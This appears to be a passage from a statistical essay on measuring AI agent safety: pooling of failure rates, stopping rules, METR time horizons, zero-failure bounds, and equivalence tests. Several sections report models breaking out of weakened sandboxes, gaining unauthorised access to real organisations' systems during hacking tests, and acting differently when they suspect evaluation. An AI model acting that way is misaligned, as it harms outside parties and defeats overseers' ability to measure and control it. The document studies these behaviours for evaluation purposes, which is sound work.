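Suppose an agent attempts 50 similar tasks three times each and destroys data in 20% of all runs. On one task, it destroys data in none of the three runs. Those runs alone give an estimated failure rate of 0% for that task, although a task with a true rate of 63% would also show no failures in three runs one time in twenty. Ignoring the differences between tasks gives an estimate of 20%. Partial pooling gives an estimate between 0% and 20%.

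The arithmetic is simplest if the tasks' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The estimate for one task is then

(f + k × m)/(n + k)

where f is the number of failures in n runs, m is the average rate for similar tasks, and k is larger when the tasks are more alike. The formula treats the average as if it were k additional runs. With k = 5, the task with no failures gets (0 + 5 × 0.2)/(3 + 5), or 12.5%. After 30 runs without a failure, the estimate would fall to 2.9%, because the task's own record would outweigh the average.

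The analyst can estimate k from repeated runs, because k equals 1/ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task.

| Correlation between runs of one task | k | Estimate after 0 failures in 3 runs | Estimate after 3 failures in 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 17% | 31% |
| 0.17 | 5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 5% | 80% |

With the correlations Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, the estimate after 0 failures in 3 runs would be between 2% and 9%, so pooling would change it only modestly.

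Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average across many tasks. With k = 5, the typical error is 21 percentage points when each task's failure rate is estimated from its own three runs, 16 points when 20% is used for every task, and 13 points with partial pooling. Partial pooling also corrects for luck when an evaluator looks for the most dangerous tasks. Among the 50 tasks, one or two will probably have 3 failures in 3 runs. Their own runs give an estimate of 100%, but the true failure rate of such tasks averages 50%.

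Pooling improves the estimates on average but makes some of them worse. If the agent really destroys data every time on one unusual task, pooling will halve the estimated failure rate for that task. An evaluator should therefore treat 3 failures in 3 runs as a reason to run the task again, whatever the pooled estimate is.

### Results on real benchmarks

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents three worked examples and a software package for fitting these models. In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The fitted accuracy was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain scores, with an interval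 wide enough to cover both. The midpoint is a sensible summary if the domains matter equally, but an evaluator could also get it by averaging the two scores.

The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical model both found significant differences on the same two. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark, the intervals were 34% to 40% and 47% to 53%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, they were 75% to 78% and 80% to 83%. With hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark, the choice of method made little difference.

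Agent evaluations usually have fewer independent tasks. In the third example, four language models made 11,650 attempts at GAIA's 165 tasks, with different amounts of reasoning. For most tasks, the attempts either all passed or all failed. A standard binomial model fits this pattern poorly, so Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. The attempts were also unevenly divided among the models, with 4,664 by o3-mini and only 789 by GPT-4.5-preview.

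*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on question-answering benchmarks and an agentic one. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. This is encouraging, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate, since a model with a very strong prior would give nearly the same estimate whatever the data.

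The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published a report in favour of such models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual standard error is too large for claims about a fixed set of questions. It is valid for claims about similar new questions, but averaging repeated trials gives narrower intervals. A hierarchical model gives the narrowest, though it requires more assumptions.

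The fitted statistical model also shows differences that an average hides. The 22 AI models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. But on the table task, their answers to any one question were more consistent, and the questions differed more from each other. An evaluator with money for more data should therefore favour new questions for the table task and repeated attempts for the logic task. The estimated difficulty of each question can also help identify faulty ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty assigned by the question writers.

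Even with a good model, an evaluator can draw the wrong conclusion by misreading its intervals. Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. If A fails in 100 of 1,000 runs and B in 1 of 10, flat priors give intervals of about 8% to 12% for A and 2% to 41% for B. This rule would call the two systems equivalent, even though B could be failing four times as often as A. To show equivalence, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between the failure rates that fits within a margin set in advance.

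### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A model that updates after every batch of runs can also tell an evaluator when to stop. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a rule based on precision. After each batch, the software computes a 97% credible interval from θ_L to θ_U for the success rate, and sampling stops when

θ_U − θ_L < δ

where δ is a width the evaluator has chosen, such as 5 percentage points. The software applies the rule to each test item, to decide how often to repeat it, and to each combination of model and task. A second rule stops sampling when additional data have almost ceased to narrow the interval. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) makes a similar proposal.

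Pilditch tested the method in nine settings with about 200 items, each attempted ten times. Pilditch ran every setting to the end while the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, 81% on average. The scores from the shortened runs differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. For pass-or-fail scores, the savings were 59% to 84%. These tests used questions and writing exercises rather than agents, and Pilditch expects smaller savings in studies that plan fewer items or repetitions.

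Stopping as soon as a conventional test becomes significant raises the false positive rate. Suppose A and B are equally safe, and an evaluator tests the difference after a first batch of runs and again after a second batch of the same size. The second test increases the rate from 5% to 8.3%. With equally spaced tests, the rate reaches about 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely. The reported difference will also be too large on average, because sampling stopped when chance had made one agent look safer.

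An evaluator who wants to test repeatedly can use a stricter threshold. With five equally spaced tests, requiring p < 0.016 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Pilditch justifies the Bayesian approach partly by the Stopping Rule Principle, the principle that the reason for stopping does not change what the collected data imply about the unknown rate. This principle does not control the false positive rate. With a flat prior, a 95% credible interval for the difference between two agents is nearly the same as a confidence interval, so an evaluator who stops when it excludes zero will get false positives about as often as one who stops when the p-value is significant. The precision rule, which is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, avoids most of this problem because the interval's width depends little on which agent is ahead.

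Narrow intervals can also miss the true value more often than they should. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained it 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. If a safety claim relied on such intervals, they would miss the true rate about one time in five.

Rare events need particular care because a series of identical results quickly narrows the interval. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Pilditch's software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ, which delays stopping. It makes no such adjustment near 100%. An evaluator studying destructive behaviour therefore needs to code destruction as 1 to get this adjustment. If safe runs are coded as 1 instead, the software doesn't widen the interval for an agent that is safe 99.5% of the time.

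### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known agent results that come from a fitted curve rather than an average. METR (2026) models the probability that an agent completes a task as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time the task takes a skilled person. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours.

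METR estimated the curves from about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and usually had each language model attempt each task eight times. No task was longer than 30 hours. METR calculated the confidence intervals by resampling families, then tasks, then attempts. The intervals often extended by a factor of two in each direction, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Even with the larger set, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were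 also becoming harder to measure.

In March, METR had also examined how much the horizons of recent models depended on the analysis.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others | lower for most recent models |
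| Correcting for errors in the human times | perhaps 30% lower (range 0% to 60%) | perhaps 20% higher (range 0% to 50%) |

Most of these results stayed within the published intervals, though mainly because the intervals were wide. METR had also found that a mistaken extra term in the fit made every curve too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Improving an agent's results can lower its fitted time horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the curve shallower. A shallower curve predicts more success on long tasks, where there are few results to correct it, so removing the failures lowered the horizon.

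METR's comparison of the curves supports modelling the agents together. METR normally fits a separate curve to each language model. It tested alternatives by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the missing results. The best predictions came from giving all the language models the same slope, an extreme form of pooling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also improved the predictions by modelling 26 AIs jointly and allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with human time. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

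Other changes move the horizons in the opposite direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the rate of growth, so the trend is better supported than any single horizon.

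Safety claims usually concern much higher reliability than 50%. Another re-analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that even the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR leaves out differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. That looks overstated, since METR fits each curve to hard and easy tasks together, so those differences already make the curve shallower. However, a statistical model cannot supply the tasks needed to measure a 99% horizon. METR (2026) estimates that a benchmark would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

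### The model is also an analysis choice

Critics can object that this approach moves analytic flexibility somewhere harder to see. The analyst has to choose the priors, the shape of the curve and which tasks to pool, and few readers can judge whether a prior is reasonable.

Small studies benefit most from pooling, but they are also where the prior has the most influence. In the first HiBayES example, Luettgau and colleagues used priors they describe as mildly informative. Their prior for the spread between domains was a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1 on the logit scale, which implies that two domains will usually differ by less than 5 percentage points. Coding and reasoning actually differed by 37 points. With 8,025 questions, the data outweighed the prior and the estimates hardly moved. If there had been only 20 questions per domain, with 9 correct in one and 17 in the other, the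 same prior would have shrunk the observed gap from 40 points to about 2. A prior with scale 1 would have left a gap of roughly 30 points.

Luettgau and colleagues accept that priors give the analyst freedom, but reply that the choices are explicit, so others can criticise them, and that analysts can check them. In a prior predictive check, the analyst simulates data from the priors alone and judges whether the results look plausible. Here the simulated domains would nearly always have had similar scores, which should have raised doubts about the scale of 0.1. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. If most real tasks pass every time or fail every time and the simulated tasks do not, the model is wrong in a way that matters. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst repeats the fit with other reasonable priors and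 reports how much the conclusion changes.

Analysts can also choose how much to pool by comparing how well different models predict results left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether a language model helps beginners more than internet access alone, fitted four statistical models to the results of five tasks. It chose the one that pooled across tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants, because that model best predicted the left-out results.

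These checks address much of the objection, but they work only where there are data. Several of METR's curves predicted missing results about equally well but gave different horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, because the curves differed most on long tasks. Where the checks do not show which model is better, the evaluator should publish the result under each, which amounts to a small specification curve. The checks also cannot be used to correct a wrong label or to determine whether a timeout counts as a failure.

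A hierarchical model is the best main analysis when agents have different numbers of runs, tasks have only a few repeats, or several judges label the same trajectories. It adds much less when two agents have attempted the same large set of tasks equally often. In that case, the average per-task difference between them is easier to explain and usually gives nearly the same answer.

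## What few failures, or none, can show about safety

In many safety tests the agent fails only a few times, or never, and evaluators using the four approaches disagree about what such a result shows. Those who read trajectories closely can draw a conclusion from one incident, while those who want more runs may object that a few incidents aren't enough evidence. Most of this disagreement disappears once evaluators state what they are claiming. One clear incident is enough to prove that a behaviour can occur. If there are no incidents, evaluators can put an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs, but they can't rule it out.

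### What one incident proves

In 2026 the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. One of the nine transcripts is enough to show that the model can do this, without a power calculation, if a reader can confirm what the agent did and what its instructions were.

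The rate is much less certain. Nine of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. That interval applies only to exercises like this one.

What an incident proves also depends on what the agent was told. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. These cases prove that Claude can break into a real system when its instructions describe a simulation, but not that it would do so without such instructions.

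Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

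Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts would not give a useful failure rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign that the agent could reach the internet. Finding all four again is also weak evidence that the search is reliable. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the wider search.

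### The limit after a clean record

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, the evaluator sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent has no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, a run of n successes would occur less than 5% of the time. The limit is about 3% for 100 runs and about 1% for 300. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, 3/n is a good approximation for more than about 30 runs. Kaur's limit of 0.57% for 520 requests comes from the exact formula.

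Before running the test, an evaluator can use the same reasoning to calculate the chance of seeing at least one failure, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| True failure rate | 20 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

If an agent fails in 1% of runs, 100 independent runs have only a 63% chance of including at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 runs, because ln 0.05/ln 0.99 is 298.1.

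A rule that allows no failures can also reject safe agents. If a company requires 299 clean runs to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, it will reject an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% about a quarter of the time. If it allowed one failure, it would need 473 runs to support the same claim.

Evaluators have to choose in advance whether to require no failures in 299 runs or allow at most one in 473. Suppose they plan 299 runs, see one failure and extend the test to 473, hoping for no more. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of runs now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

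### Ten scenarios, thirty times each

Safety scenarios take time to build, so evaluators often repeat a few of them many times. Consider 300 clean runs that consist of 30 attempts at each of 10 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.2 between attempts at the same scenario. The effective sample size is

300/(1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44

and the upper limit for scenarios of this kind becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/44), or about 6.6% instead of 1%. Further repeats hardly help. Even with unlimited attempts, the effective sample size could not exceed 10/0.2 = 50, which gives a limit of 5.8%.

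The 6.6% is approximate because the formula for effective sample size describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. The true limit depends on how failures are spread across scenarios. Suppose the agent fails in a quarter of its runs on 26% of scenarios and never fails on the others. The correlation is then about 0.2 and the overall failure rate is 6.5%, yet ten scenarios chosen at random would include none of the dangerous ones about one time in twenty. In this case the approximation works well. If the scenarios' failure rates instead follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the limit is only about 3.3%.

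An evaluator can't choose between these possibilities, or even estimate the correlation, from a clean record, because every result is the same. They have to use a value from a less safe agent or a similar behaviour. With 0.304, the lowest correlation that Mustahsan and colleagues found on GAIA, the approximate limit would be 9%. GAIA isn't a safety test, so that value may not carry over, but it shows how much the limit depends on the assumed correlation.

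### When the judge misses failures

A record may be clean only because the judge overlooked something. If the judge catches a share s of real failures and never flags a harmless run, it will flag runs at a rate of s × p, and the upper limit on p becomes

(1 − 0.05^(1/n))/s

If a judge catches 70% of failures, 300 independent runs without a flag give an upper limit of 1.4% on the failure rate, instead of 1%. A 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1% of runs then requires 427 runs instead of 299. For the ten repeated scenarios, the approximate upper limit rises from 6.6% to 9.4%.

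This adjustment assumes that the judge misses failures more or less at random. If the judge never detects one kind of failure, perhaps because the evidence is on a server outside the log, no number of clean labels can put an upper limit on how often that kind occurs. The value of s is also an estimate, often from a small set of human labels, and that uncertainty should raise the limit further.

### Why the usual interval collapses at zero

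When the observed failure rate is zero, its standard error is also zero, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether there were five runs or five thousand. With 3 failures in 100 runs, the interval extends from −0.3% to 6.3%, even though a failure rate can't be negative.

The normal approximation causes this. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, but when failures are rare, a good match takes many more runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found the same collapse in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, and simulated tests to measure how often such intervals fail.

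One simulation study drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 artificial data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. It tested how often intervals calculated by several methods contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, were also too narrow. Like the usual interval, they have zero width when no failures are observed, because resampling a hundred clean runs produces only clean runs.

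The shortfall from 95% to 92.5% is an average over success rates that were mostly far from 0 and 1. Failure rates in safety tests are usually close to zero, where the shortfall can be much larger. If the true rate is 1% and the evaluator makes 100 runs, the chance of no failures is 37%. In that case the interval shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

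Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval includes every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from p itself instead of from the observed rate. After no failures, its upper end is z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96. The other is a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After f failures in n runs, the posterior is

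Beta(1 + f, 1 + n − f)

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

| Upper limit after no failures | 20 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual normal interval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson interval | 16.1% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Bayesian interval, uniform prior | 16.1% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Zero-failure bound | 13.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The zero-failure bound is lower because it is one-sided. It puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper end, while the other two methods split it between both ends. Either convention is reasonable, but a report should state which one it uses, because two companies with identical clean records could publish different limits.

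Neither replacement corrects for repeated scenarios by itself. Bowyer and colleagues ran a second set of simulations in which questions came in groups of varying difficulty, and found that Miller's clustered standard error also gave unreliable intervals when there was little data. They prefer Bayesian methods for this case because the analyst can build the groups into the model.

### Three Claude models in a weakened sandbox

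Evaluators run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agents can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives a model routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something helpful outside them. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had published results apparently from the same test. Claude Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, as *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported.

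The measured rate depends heavily on how the behaviour is defined. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that Siren counts three outcomes separately: trying to reach outside, using something found there, and using it without reasonable grounds to think this was allowed. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the first occurred in 21% to 32% of scenarios and the third in 0.6% to 1.6%. The 3.1% and 3.3% lie between those ranges, so they probably measure the second. The same model can therefore have a rate of about 1%, 3% or 25%, depending on which outcome is counted. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the third outcome occurred in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5.

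The power formula for two proportions shows how differently the three figures should be read. For 80% power at the 5% threshold, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

independent scenarios. Separating 3.1% from 3.3% takes roughly 120,000 per model, while separating 3.3% from 39% takes about 17. The normal approximation is poor for counts that small. An exact test with 17 scenarios per model has about 67% power, and two dozen would be enough.

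Siren has just over 1,700 scenarios. If the published rates came from that many, they correspond to about 53 scenarios for Mythos 5.2 and 56 for Opus 5.5. The rate for Mythos 5.2 is 0.2 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.4 to +1.0. A test of this size had about a 6% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points, so the order of these two models is almost uninformative. The fall from 39% is far too large to be sampling error.

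Both models faced the same kinds of scenario, so a paired comparison could be more precise. Its variance depends on how often one model fails and the other does not. If half of their failures occurred in the same scenarios, the number of scenarios required would fall from about 120,000 to about 63,000, which is still about 37 times as many as Siren has.

The scenarios are not fully independent either, because 杨 reports that they share 26 sandboxes, or about 65 per sandbox. If outcomes within a sandbox had a correlation of only 0.05, the 1,700 scenarios would provide as much information about sandboxes in general as about 400 independent ones. The 95% Wilson interval for the 3.1% rate would then run from 1.8% to 5.3%, instead of 2.4% to 4.0%.

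Siren also produced almost no failures when Anthropic combined three precautions: a description of the sandbox and its rules, a tool for reporting weaknesses, and an automatic check on each action before it runs. The rate of unjustified use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each of the five models faced all 1,700 scenarios, the zero-failure bound is 0.18% for independent scenarios and about 0.7% with the correlation of 0.05. Even the higher bound is well below Mythos 5's rate of 25.8% without the precautions, so they clearly work in scenarios of this kind.

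### Showing that two agents are about equally safe

A test can fail to find a difference between two agents simply because it is small. If each agent fails in 3 of 100 runs, the observed difference is zero and no test will be significant. But the 95% interval for the difference extends almost 5 points in each direction, so one agent could be failing several times as often as the other. A company's report of "no significant difference" between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 therefore wouldn't show that the models are equally safe, and the easiest way for a developer to get that result would be to run fewer tests.

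An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator starts by assuming that the agents differ by at least some margin Δ and needs evidence to reject that assumption.

1. Before seeing any results, choose the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
2. Test whether the data rule out a difference of +Δ or more, and separately whether they rule out −Δ or less, each at the 5% level.
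3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests uses a single 5% tail. For Mythos 5.2 minus Opus 5.5, with 1,700 independent scenarios each, the interval runs from −1.2 to +0.8 points. The models count as equivalent with a margin of 2 points but not with a margin of 1 point. An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing the interval could therefore get either answer.

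A buyer deciding whether to upgrade may care only that the new model isn't worse. A non-inferiority test checks this using only the upper half of the equivalence test. The upper end of the interval, +0.8, is below 1, so Mythos 5.2 passes with a 1-point margin, although it fails the equivalence test.

Showing that two models have equivalent failure rates takes more scenarios when the margin is narrower. If both models truly had a failure rate of 3.2%, showing equivalence with 80% power would take about 1,300 independent scenarios per model for a margin of 2 percentage points, 5,300 for 1 point and 21,000 for half a point.

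Margins in percentage points can also be misleading when failures are rare. Two agents with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.9% are within a 1-point margin, but the second fails nine times as often. If the failure is a deleted customer database, a margin on the ratio of the rates, or a much smaller margin in points, would be more sensible. The evaluator has to justify the choice by how much extra harm the user could accept.

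### From test scenarios to deployment

These limits apply only to scenarios like those tested. Siren's scenarios are designed to tempt the model, and the models run without the safeguards of the finished products. According to 杨, Anthropic cautions that its results cannot be read as the probability of the same behaviour in real use. The real rate may well be lower, since few ordinary tasks combine a weak sandbox with something useful just outside it.

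The failure rate could also be higher for a different mix of tasks. Suppose an agent always destroys data when it encounters one unusual backup system, which 1% of its users have. A test that leaves out this system could produce ten thousand clean runs and an upper limit of 0.03%. That limit would be correct for the tested scenarios, but the true rate among users would be 1%, more than 30 times higher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limitation of its own assessment, that misaligned behaviour occurring only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

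Even a low failure rate also produces many incidents when an agent has many users. At the 1% limit from 300 clean runs, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could cause up to 100 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about 30,000 clean, independent runs. Few evaluators can run that many long tasks before release, so some of the evidence has to come from monitoring during use. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no overtly malicious actions. During external testing, however, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this incident as low in severity, but it illustrates that a clean result covers only the behaviours and situations that someone examined.

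The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic examined this in its audits of Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal states. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the suspicion had affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Its main criticism is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

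The direction is not obvious. A model might avoid harm because it expects someone to be checking, or take more risks because it assumes that nothing in a simulation is real. A simple calculation shows what the first possibility would imply. If a model never fails when it suspects a test, and does so in a share a of runs, only the remaining 1 − a are informative. The upper limit on its failure rate when it suspects nothing is then

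(1 − 0.05^(1/n))/(1 − a)

With a = 0.43, the limit after 300 clean runs rises from 1.0% to 1.7%. The same correction, applied to the Siren results with the shares from the audits, gives 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2% for Opus 5.5, which reverses their order. The audits and Siren are different tests, so these figures are not real estimates, but they are another reason to ignore the 0.2-point difference.

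The fall from 39% to 3.1% is harder to explain this way. Suppose Mythos 5.2 were just as likely as Mythos 5 to use outside material when it suspected nothing, and suspicion had no effect on Mythos 5. Suspicion would then have to prevent the behaviour in 92% of the newer model's runs, more than twice the share in the audits. An evaluator could test the explanation directly by giving the model matched versions of each scenario, some with obvious signs of a test and some without, and comparing the failure rates. Even that would not rule out the possibility that the model recognises both versions as tests, in which case extra clean runs would provide no evidence about its behaviour in use.

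## How far safety results move when the analysis changes

An evaluator deciding between more runs and more analyses needs to know which source of error is larger. Published comparisons often make this hard to tell because they change the test and the analysis together. If the evaluator in the disk-space example gives the agent 60 minutes instead of 30, the agent produces new trajectories, and a large shift in the reported rate may reflect a real change in its behavior. If the evaluator keeps the old trajectories and starts counting timeouts as unsafe, only the reported rate changes, and a large shift means that the result depends on the analysis as well as the trajectories.

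### Institutes that tested the same model

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks in late 2024. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, although all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes compared code and logs and traced the differences to how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much they let it write. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

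The British and American scores had margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match the standard errors for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Singapore's first score differed from the American one by 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.0, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Singapore could have corrected the answer extraction without running the model again, so it counts as a choice of analysis. The length limit is part of the set-up, because a model that runs out of space never writes its answer. The institutes did not report how much each contributed to the gap.

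On SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the UK and US institutes deliberately used different prompts. The UK prompt gave basic instructions and scored 73.3. The US prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and which the US institute had spent time improving, scored 82.7. The difference in set-up produced a gap of 9.4 points, or about 19 standard errors.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the institutes' third joint exercise, a 2025 test of agents. British, Australian and EU teams ran two models on two sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts per task. They started from a shared configuration and then varied the settings. A higher temperature made one model less accurate and barely affected the other. Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and changing a single tool or prompt had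 no significant effect. These results suggest that many changes to the set-up matter little, but they do not prove it because the exercise had limited statistical power.

The agents encountered faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. An analyst could count those failures or exclude the tasks, and UK AISI does not settle which to do.

### Scaffolds in agent benchmarks

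Replacing the whole scaffold can have a much larger effect than changing one setting. Many recent papers call the scaffold a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as three procedures: C builds the context that the model sees, U carries out the model's action, and T decides when to stop. At each step

c_t = C(s_t)

a_t ~ π(· | c_t)

(o_t, s_t+1) ~ U(· | s_t, a_t)

where s_t is the state of the task, including its files, history and remaining budget. The model determines only π, the probability of each action a_t given the context c_t. The harness determines the rest, including the observation o_t that comes back, so the same model can behave differently in two harnesses.

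According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of harness changed scores on the coding benchmark Claw-SWE-Bench by 27.4 points when the prompt, budget, workspace and grader were fixed. The choice of model changed them by 29.4 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) examines public results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5 scored 33.9% with the Mini-SWE-Agent harness and 49.6% with Codex CLI. The benchmark has 89 tasks and requires five attempts at each. Even if every attempt's outcome were pure chance, the standard error of this 15.7-point gap would be only about 3.3 points.

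The GPT-5 gap is the difference between the lowest and highest results, and such a gap grows with the number of harnesses tested. Leaderboard entries may also differ in ways other than the harness. In the flight-delay study, by contrast, the average scores of different scaffolds were less than one standard deviation apart.

The effect of a harness also depends on the model. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares harnesses across several models on a common set of tasks. According to *Doc2Harness*, it concludes that evaluators should attribute ability to the combination of model and harness rather than to the model alone. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which tests five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks, cites *Harness-Bench*'s finding that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness. A company comparing its agent with a rival's could therefore gain an advantage by testing both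 models in the harness that suits its own.

### Six models and three scaffolds

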